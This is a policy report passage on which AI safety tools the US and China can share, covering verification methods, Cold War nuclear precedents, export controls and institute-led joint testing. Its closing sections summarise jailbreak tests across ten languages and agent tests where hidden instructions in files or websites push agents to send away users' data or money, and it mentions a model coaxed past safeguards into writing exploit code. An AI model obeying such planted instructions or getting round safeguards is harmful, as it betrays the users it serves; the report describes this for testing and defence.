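Protocols give away even less because they mostly record what all the parties already know, and nobody needs access to a model to draft one. They can still favour one side. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards, and Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese actors have used this requirement to justify making foreign companies in China follow telecommunications standards that those actors had largely shaped. The researchers regard such misuse as the exception.

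The ratings are too coarse for decisions about individual tools. The "infrastructure" category covers both a shared computing cluster and evaluation frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot. Bucknall and colleagues think these frameworks are unlikely to expose sensitive national systems, and they consider software for running evaluations safer to share than the evaluation methods themselves. A government that relied only on the table would be too cautious about sharing Inspect.

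A larger limitation is that Bucknall and colleagues don't weigh benefits. They mention some, such as results that countries can compare, but leave a proper study of them to others. A protocol is safe to share because it contains little that is new to the rival, which also limits how much safer it can make the rival's AI. In the earlier example of states A and B, A can't tell from a low risk rating how many accidents a tool would prevent, so a riskier tool could be the better one to share.

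The Carnegie Endowment (2026) comes close to making that case. It considers approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities, such as discovering pathogens or escaping human control, among the most valuable things the United States and China could exchange. Bucknall and colleagues see a moderate risk of exposing sensitive information in the area that includes these tests. But the Carnegie Endowment has only "limited and strategic sharing" in mind, and an approach to testing can be shared without the dangerous questions, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The Carnegie Endowment also describes frontier safety research as a newer field in China, so the United States might at first teach more than it learned, which a government worried about relative gains would count against the exchange.

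### Checking a claim without seeing everything

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), twelve authors from China and the West argue that countries will pursue shared safety commitments more confidently if they can check that others are keeping them. They say this could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders. Two of the twelve, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, had also worked on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two papers don't provide fully independent support for verification.

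After drawing lessons from past cooperation, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn a goal into concrete claims that somebody can check. "Developers should test their models carefully" is too vague to verify. A checkable version might be that the model with a certain digital fingerprint completed a certain test before its release. They then set out three complementary ways to check such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

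Oversight depends on people and institutions, such as inspectors who visit a data centre or auditors who examine its records. It needs little new technology, but it is the approach most likely to reveal more than the host intended.

Cryptographic proof can reduce that exposure. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's data or its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers could also keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Proving that a test took place does not prove that the model is safe. Bucknall and colleagues call mathematical methods for proving that an AI system meets a specification "severely underdeveloped" and inadequate for language models.

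Verification through infrastructure relies on computing hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to use it: controlling where AI hardware goes and changing its design. A scheme in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines special-purpose devices in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The separate centre could run computations on private material without disclosing it.

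Combining these approaches makes sense. For example, a cryptographic record may prove that a company tested one model, but not that the company has declared all its models. An inspector or a device attached to the chips might detect an undeclared model.

Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on the mechanisms. Trust in the research matters because a country that didn't help to build a checking device has good reason to suspect a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour cooperation that starts as low as possible in the layers of hardware and software that a check depends on. Verification does well in their ratings, but it may require the joint engineering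 that rivals find hardest. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem during the Cold War.

### Nuclear locks and a measured explosion

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing them benefited the United States because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that neither government wanted. Bucknall and colleagues draw on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the November 2026 paper. They say sharing was also possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

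The second precedent involved far more contact. In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, according to the National Academies. They did not ratify it for years because they disagreed about how to verify it. Relations improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in 1987 both governments sent senior weapons scientists to Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to settle the disagreement by exploding a nuclear device at each country's test site and letting both teams measure both explosions. The foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement in Moscow at the end of May 1988.

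Each team brought its own instruments, according to the James Martin Center's *Lab-to-Lab* history. By June there were 34 American technicians at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists were in Nevada, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. Photographs in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show US Air Force personnel securing 130,000 pounds (about 59 tonnes) of measuring equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk in July.

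The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988. The White House said that day that it wanted to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX, the American measuring system (Reagan Library, 1988). CORRTEX works out the size of an explosion from the speed at which the shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby. After the Soviet explosion on 14 September, the White House said the experiments had shown the system to be effective and non-intrusive. The White House was judging its own preferred method, but the two sides later agreed on verification and ratified the treaty in 1990, sixteen years after signing it.

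Neither country had to stop competing. In the August statement, the White House said that the United States would have to continue nuclear testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, later said that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, rather than the measuring procedures. The James Martin Center traces cooperation between the two countries' weapons scientists to this experiment. But political relations had improved before the experiment, so it is better evidence that rivals can cooperate once their leaders want an agreement than that technical work can bring hostile leaders together.

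### How far the comparison holds for AI

Perhaps the closest AI equivalent of the nuclear lock is a tool that stops an agent from taking a serious step without its operator's permission. The leading country has a similar reason to share it, since a rival's uncontrolled agent could cause a crisis that nobody intended. But an agent that reliably waits for permission is also more useful, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The early locks were also easy to describe in general terms, but fitting a control tool to an advanced model may require engineers to see how the model works.

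The 1988 experiment suggests a good rule for joint testing: each side should measure with equipment it trusts. Two AI institutes could do this by running their own test software on the same model in a sealed environment, but their results would be harder to interpret. The scientists in 1988 measured one physical quantity, which the treaty limited to 150 kilotons. There is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, and two teams can get different scores from the same model if one is better at drawing out its capabilities. A developer can also retrain the model after the test. Access is another difference, because the weapons scientists worked for the governments that signed the agreement, while private companies hold many of the most capable AI models and would have to let the testers in.

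The comparison works better for hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that, if AI development depends on thousands of specialised chips, preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. The preparation includes affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information, and an incomplete first system that governments could quickly extend once they had the political will. This is encouraging for an agreement about large training runs, but much less relevant to a content filter or a set of test questions, which somebody can copy onto an ordinary computer without leaving anything for an inspector to count.

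### What to publish, share under conditions or keep national

The nuclear cases don't provide a rule for deciding which parts of a software tool to share. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's case for selective disclosure, offers a starting point. Published in 2026 by ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry, it makes openness the default. Evaluators should at least report what they wanted to measure, how they measured it, which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest.

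People sharing a safety tool can describe how they built and checked a dataset about weapons or cyberattacks instead of releasing it, and perhaps publish artificial examples. They should also withhold ways around a model's safeguards, as well as some ordinary test questions to keep them out of training data. Withholding only a few questions won't help much, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion would substantially reduce the problem, but does not give an exact amount.

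ISED distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, trusted parties such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developer of the model. This system mainly guards against malicious users and spoiled tests. A government that also worries about a rival state has to ask whether the rival already knows the material. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies this test to general technical measures of AI progress. Leading companies in the United States and China probably understand these measures already, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries.

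Combining these considerations with the four risks gives roughly this sorting for the United States and China:

| Treatment | Tools and material | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Evaluation frameworks, testing protocols, content filters, tests for false or biased statements, source code of verification software | Rivals know most of it already, or outsiders need to inspect it |
| Share under conditions | Unpublished ordinary test questions, ways around a model's safeguards, access to a model for joint tests, verification hardware | It helps the other side improve safety, but open access would spoil it or expose too much |
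| Keep national | Datasets about weapons or cyberattacks, weaknesses in a country's own networks, powerful elicitation techniques that the rival lacks, details of how developers protect model weights | The content could do harm in a rival's hands, and the rival may not have it |

How a tool should be shared also depends on the partner. ISED would allow evaluators to share dangerous datasets with carefully vetted recipients who need them. This is feasible between close allies but hard to imagine between the American and Chinese governments. Even friendly countries should withhold some information from each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share...*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the other members of the Network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

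Rivals need conditions that work without much trust. A promise not to copy secret test questions is worth little if nobody can check it. A secure computing environment would be better, because the evaluator could run the questions on a model without showing them to its developer. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that this can keep test data private. Findings about weak safeguards are simpler to handle. If an American evaluator discovers a way around a Chinese model's safeguards, telling the developer helps protect users everywhere, including Americans who have downloaded the model, and doesn't require publishing the method.

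Elicitation is the hardest to classify because some techniques are common knowledge and others are closely held. The prompt "Think step by step" is now so familiar that keeping it secret would achieve nothing. The Network's public testing protocol includes advice on elicitation, and its introduction says that businesses and governments outside the Network will need good evaluators too. The United States is a member, so it has evidently accepted that general advice on elicitation can be public. But a new technique that sharply raises a model's performance on cyberattacks would be worth keeping secret, at least until the other side discovered it.

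## What laws and sanctions do to shared technical projects

A government's own laws may hinder the sharing of a tool it has judged safe to share. Export controls restrict sending listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Sanctions go further and forbid most dealings with the people and organisations a government names. Legislators did not have AI safety tools in mind when they wrote these laws. How the laws affect a tool depends mostly on whether it is public, and on which country's law binds the people who run it and the people who receive it.

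### When US export law covers a safety tool

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. According to BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, they cover almost everything in the United States and everything of American origin anywhere in the world, with some exclusions. Not every item they cover needs a licence.

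If American engineers write the suite that tests banking agents and publish it, export law doesn't stop a developer in Hangzhou from downloading it, because published software is outside the regulations. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official definition, unclassified software is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. *The EAR and Open Source Software*, a guide from the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Linux and many other projects, describes this as an advantage of working in the open. It adds that projects with non-standard cryptography may have to take one more step before their code counts as published. Few test suites contain such cryptography, but software that proves a test took place without revealing the model might.

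The engineers would then look at what they had held back. If they kept most of the tasks secret, the code that runs those tasks is unpublished software, which the regulations cover. It is less clear whether the regulations cover the questions themselves, because they cover unpublished information only if it is "technology", roughly what somebody needs to develop, produce or use a product. A list of questions about bank transfers may not qualify.

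BIS keeps a control list of sensitive items and puts everything else it regulates into a class called EAR99. A banking test would very probably be EAR99. The engineers could send it to most countries without a licence, but would need one for an embargoed country or certain organisations. A cyberattack test that contains working intrusion tools might be on the control list.

Conversation can also be an export. Under Part 734, an engineer "releases" technology by explaining it to a foreigner or letting a foreigner inspect it. Giving a foreign colleague in the United States source code covered by the regulations is a "deemed export" to that colleague's country. An American who advises a Chinese team on a private call about adapting the public suite may therefore be exporting technology if the advice goes beyond what is already public. The same advice posted on an open forum would count as published.

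The law therefore restricts fully open tools the least. It causes the most trouble for material that evaluators would rather share under conditions, such as hidden test questions or a way around a model's safeguards. Evaluators could avoid the legal problem by publishing this material, but that would ruin the test.

### Listed organisations and the exception for standards

The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. An exporter generally needs a licence to send them any item the regulations cover, including EAR99 items that an unlisted company in the same country could receive without one.

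The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List on 16 May 2019. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, it took more than five years to work out what this meant for technical standards. Within a week BIS issued a temporary licence so that American companies could go on developing 5G mobile standards alongside Huawei. A June 2020 rule replaced the licence, but allowed only limited releases of low-level technology in bodies that met its definition of a standards organisation. American companies stopped sharing information where other listed firms took part, and standards bodies began to regard the United States as a poor place to meet. In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to other listed organisations, but not to those listed under certain newer provisions, a group of more than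 400 organisations by 2024. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

In July 2024 BIS took work on standards out of the regulations, on two conditions. The software or technology must be EAR99, be controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belong to one of a few named groups, such as certain cryptography. The standard must already be public, or its developers must intend to publish it. BIS judged that the security threat from Americans dropping out of standards work "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed firms. This reasoning is close to Snidal's argument that a state that refuses to cooperate falls behind states that cooperate.

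BIS defines a standard as a document that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, including procedures for checking that a product conforms. A testing protocol like the Network's seems to fit. If so, American engineers could draft one with Huawei engineers and send them low-level sample code for it, as long as everyone meant to publish the result. They couldn't use the exception to build a private monitoring product together. The exception therefore favours the kind of tool that Bucknall and colleagues rated safest for rivals.

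A project can check its partners' names against a list, but finding out who owns them is harder. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, a foundation that shares unpublished material with its members will have to find out who owns each of them.

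### Eighteen days without two models

BIS can also restrict a single company's exports by informing it privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In June 2026 it used one to require a licence for exports of AI models.

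Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. The letter arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It immediately barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

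The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable to find software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. In its defence, Anthropic said it then found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the US government was worried about misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

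Lawyers had little reason to expect the order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

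The order could easily have stopped a shared safety tool from working, although it didn't apply to any. A test suite that uses an American model to grade answers fails when that model becomes unavailable. Its maintainers can switch to another grader, but the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. An open model they have already downloaded is safer. The order may also make developers warier of outside testing, because one finding about one safeguard led to a worldwide shutdown.

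A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the control-list category for model weights, which the administration had declined to enforce, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Computing power counts as significant at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or about 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. A shared testing centre in Switzerland that served Chinese developers on that scale would need American permission for its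 chips, although most tests of a finished model take far less computing power.

### Flaw reports and data in China

China has its own lists. In April 2025 its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also barred 11 from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The ministry has suspended both measures under a trade agreement with the United States, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026. These suspensions end at about the same time as BIS's suspension of its ownership rule. Both governments can restore the restrictions if trade talks fail, so a shared project that needs several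 years of cooperation can't count on the suspensions lasting.

A Chinese rule on software flaws probably matters more for shared tools. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other authorities issued it on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie. A company that learns of a security flaw in its network product must report it to the ministry within two days, a deadline that Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still lists. SESEC, a European standards office in China, says the report includes the product's name and version, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do.

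*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) argues that China uses this system to turn software flaws into weapons. The industry ministry shares its data with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, according to *Dakota Cary*, the Atlantic Council's summary of their research. Intelligence officers could then learn of a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it. The rule also restricts publishing a flaw before there is a fix. Binary Defense, a security company, says that researchers may not share such information with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

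A duty to report flaws can also protect the public, because a government that learns of a flaw early can warn hospitals and power companies. Since September 2026 the European Union has required manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours if attackers are already using them. American companies report mostly by choice, and American intelligence agencies keep secret some of the flaws they find.

The penalties can affect people who help a shared project. In late November 2021, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program used in a vast amount of software, and privately reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the program. A month later, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about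 the flaw, according to the Atlantic Council.

If an engineer at a Chinese company discovers that an AI agent can escape the sealed environment in which Inspect tests it, the engineer is allowed to tell the British maintainers, because they make the product, but apparently not an American institute that uses it. The employer may also have to inform the Chinese government. The maintainers would have to fix the flaw quickly and assume that somebody else already knows about it. It is less clear whether a way around a chatbot's safeguards counts as a flaw in a network product.

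American rules restrict exports of some information about cyberattacks, while the Chinese rule gives a multinational company's Chinese subsidiary two days to report a flaw. The law firm Linklaters warns that the timing alone will make it difficult to comply with both, and a company that fails to do so faces penalties from one government or the other.

China also restricts data exports. Under rules from March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the public interest if it leaked. It also needs the assessment to export personal information about more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. Smaller exports of personal information usually require a standard contract or a certificate, and a company that exports non-sensitive information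 about fewer than 100,000 people is generally exempt. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

A Chinese team can therefore contribute invented test questions to a shared suite without much trouble. Real conversations between users and a chatbot are more useful for learning how people get hurt, but they are full of health problems, money worries and names. A Chinese developer would need approval to add a large collection of them to an international monitoring dataset, or would first have to remove everything that identifies a person. A test based on real weaknesses in China's power grid would probably be important data at any size.

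### Where an organisation has its legal seat

Governments have already interfered in several ways with infrastructure that engineers share. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many leading technical journals, is a New York corporation. In late May 2019, soon after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on its trade restriction list, the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers. Its managers feared that showing them an unpublished manuscript might be an illegal export. Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society.

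The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The definition of "published" covers manuscripts that authors send to journal reviewers, American or foreign, for publication. The IEEE had therefore forbidden something the law allowed. It said it had wanted to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk. It could correct the mistake within days because it had lawyers and the department answered quickly. A small open-source project without lawyers or a quick government answer might leave such a ban in place for years.

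The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an American non-profit, connects teams that deal with cyberattacks at companies, universities and governments so they can warn one another. In September 2019, FIRST suspended Huawei's membership because of the changes in US export rules. The exemption for published information helped less here because members often exchange warnings in confidence.

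FIRST went further in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its board suspended all members from Russia and Belarus, whether or not a sanctions list named them. Teams there could still use FIRST's public system for rating the severity of software flaws, but they lost their place in its private exchanges, and the remaining members lost those teams' contributions. A commenter on the American standards rules told BIS that organisations kept out of information-sharing by restrictions miss time-sensitive news of cyber incidents, threats and flaws. A similar forum for AI incidents would face the same choice in a war, when its members' warnings would be most valuable.

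The RISC-V Foundation, a Delaware non-profit, tried to avoid such trouble by moving to Switzerland. RISC-V is a free specification for the basic instructions a processor understands, and companies in many countries, including China, design chips around it. The foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, announced the move in November 2019. The foundation hadn't faced any restrictions, but members around the world had said they would be more comfortable if it weren't incorporated in the United States. The board approved the move, and the members' new Swiss association was formed in March 2020.

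The move reassured the association's members, but in October 2023 lawmakers from both parties in Congress still urged the Biden administration to restrict American companies' work on RISC-V with China. The Commerce Department later said it was reviewing the risks. American regulations apply to American technology abroad, and Congress can restrict Americans wherever the association has its seat. The public specification probably protects RISC-V more than the Swiss seat does. The Swiss seat changes who can give orders to the association itself, whereas a seat in Beijing would only have replaced American orders with Chinese ones.

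### One government's contract

Security teams around the world use the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each known software flaw a number so that everyone knows which one is meant. The American non-profit MITRE has run it since 1999. Hundreds of companies and other organisations in many countries assign numbers, but the US government funds the central service through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

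On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by eleven months within hours of the deadline. The scare came from one agency's late renewal, not a dispute between countries, but security teams worldwide still had to consider how they would work if the catalogue stopped issuing new numbers.

Several groups then tried to reduce dependence on Washington. On 16 April, some of the catalogue's board members announced a CVE Foundation to move the programme away from a single government sponsor. An emergency response team in Luxembourg launched a decentralised numbering system. In May the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database, which it had been preparing under an earlier law. More databases give users a backup, but if each numbers flaws differently, people lose the common name that made the catalogue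 useful.

CISA's extension ran to March 2026, and the catalogue has continued past that date. In a September 2025 plan, the agency said it would keep leading the programme and look into other sources of funding. It has good reason to seek them even if it never misses another deadline, because foreign users who pay none of the costs have no say in whether the contract continues.

Inspect also depends on one government, but its users could keep running the last version if the funding stopped. A catalogue of new flaws or a monitoring service for AI incidents would be out of date within days, so these services need a second funder more urgently than software does.

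### What a fork can rescue

Users of an open-source project who disagree with its owner can make a fork, an independent copy that they may develop without the owner's consent. The dispute over Russian developers of Linux shows how useful this right is in practice. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Maintainers look after its parts and review and forward changes that others propose.

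On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior developers, removed about a dozen names from the official list of maintainers. Most had Russian email addresses. In the note with the change, he cited only "various compliance requirements" and said that people could return if they supplied enough documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed five days later that he wouldn't reverse the change. After an angry discussion, another maintainer, James Bottomley, passed on the lawyers' explanation that people could not be maintainers if their employers were on the US Treasury's sanctions list or controlled by a company on it. Bottomley added that much of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States, so the project couldn't ignore US law.

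Treasury sanctions restrict dealings with a listed party even when the subject is free software. They are separate from BIS's export controls, which were not the obstacle for Linux because its code is published. Anyone in Russia can still download Linux, but American developers have to avoid working with an engineer in his or her role at a sanctioned company. In guidance issued in January 2025, the Linux Foundation advised particular care with two-way exchanges, such as helping a sanctioned party improve its code. An open licence therefore protects users' access to a shared safety tool, but it does not protect a contributor's place in the project.

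The removed maintainers' code stayed in the kernel. Russia's digital ministry responded by talking about an alternative Linux community with countries willing to take part. The licence allows such a fork, but it would start without the people who maintain the code. The main kernel has a new release about every two months, each with more than 10,000 changes. The fork's developers would have to bring those changes over and check them, or gradually fall behind on security fixes. Russia and China could do this for a project they considered vital, but a threat to fork from most other countries wouldn't be very credible.

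A test framework is much smaller than Linux, so forking it is more practical, and Inspect's licence allows it. If the British government shut out Chinese contributors, they could continue from the last public version, and developers elsewhere could choose which version to follow. Over time, though, comparing scores from the two versions would take extra work.

Outsiders cannot, however, fork the hidden tasks in the banking suite, because they have never seen them. If only an American organisation holds these tasks, a letter from the US government could cut off every foreign user within hours. Keeping a second copy with an organisation in another country would prevent that, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the tasks from.

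## Government AI safety institutes as coordinators

Several governments already have AI safety institutes that could coordinate shared tools. These institutes have public money, specialist staff and sometimes access to models that companies haven't released. But each institute's government sets its budget and purpose, and the British and American governments have made quite different choices.

### What the British and American institutes bring

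The American institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The British budget is therefore roughly $80 million. The UK institute has spent part of it on tools that anyone can use, including Inspect and RealityTest, and it now coordinates the Network.

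The American institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of its work so far appears under the name CAISI.

CAISI's main asset is its access to AI models, which a private foundation could hardly match. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced them, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past them. Experts from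 other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

This access depends on the companies' consent, and the British institute has also relied on voluntary cooperation. The European Union's AI Office, another member of the Network, is in a stronger position because it enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

CAISI has a close relationship with a regulator. The US Department of Commerce expects it to work regularly with BIS, the bureau whose letter led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. A company that shows CAISI a weakness may worry about who else will learn of it, which could make the company less frank.

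CAISI has also had an unsettled year. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director took over as acting head. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared. The center has still released draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do something, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. Other institutes can use guidance like this, but they can't learn from the center's test results unless it shares them.

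### Ten members and a new name

The Network started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have never been members. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made the UK its coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented this as a sharper focus on the science of measurement.

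Ten governments can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on how much risk to tolerate, so measurement is an easier subject for them than safety. In February 2026 the members published eight areas of consensus. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures, and should write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members also listed five unsettled questions, including whether an evaluator needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm.

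The institutes then divided some of the open questions among themselves. By the time they met in Seoul in July, Singapore had written about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada had argued for selective disclosure, and France had advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a result could change. This is coordination in the sense used by Bucknall and colleagues. Each institute worked alone on its part of a common list, without having to share a model or a budget.

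The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, released its first best-practice guide, the testing protocol on automated evaluation described earlier, at the same time as the Seoul meeting. The guide is narrowly aimed at outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It doesn't cover how to build a test, interpret the results, probe a model's safeguards, or test agents. The members had already devoted two joint exercises to safeguards and agents, so they evidently found it easier to experiment together on these subjects than to agree on advice. The UK AI Security Institute says the next round of guidance will focus particularly on agents.

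### Testing the same models in ten languages

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. In February 2025 a larger group tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore's institute ran up to 699 prompts per language on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Some prompts were innocent, while others asked for help with crimes, privacy breaches or intellectual property violations, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking). A third model judged each answer, and people at the institutes checked its judgments in languages they knew.

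The human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. The models were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. But on privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

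The automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then helped. In one exchange, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

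The scores are a poor basis for ranking languages because each came from a single run, few people reviewed each language, and some teams translated only part of the material. The institutes also applied different laws. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but assessed the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to elicit misuse involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A common translation guide wouldn't have solved this problem, because a request that is illegal in one country can be harmless in another.

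### Testing agents

All ten members except the United States took part in a test of AI agents in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK led a separate part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two agents were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email. One agent ran on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open one.

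Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only by refusing. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or website with hidden instructions to send away the user's data or money. The remaining tasks were vague or risky in a way the user hadn't noticed. For example, a user might ask the agent to post a set of tweets, one of which contains a password.

The agent with the closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed about 23%. These low rates partly reflect poor tool use rather than unsafe behavior. In the vague or risky tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't operate the tools, even if it did no harm, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed during execution. A more capable agent might avoid these failures, but it could be either safer or more dangerous.

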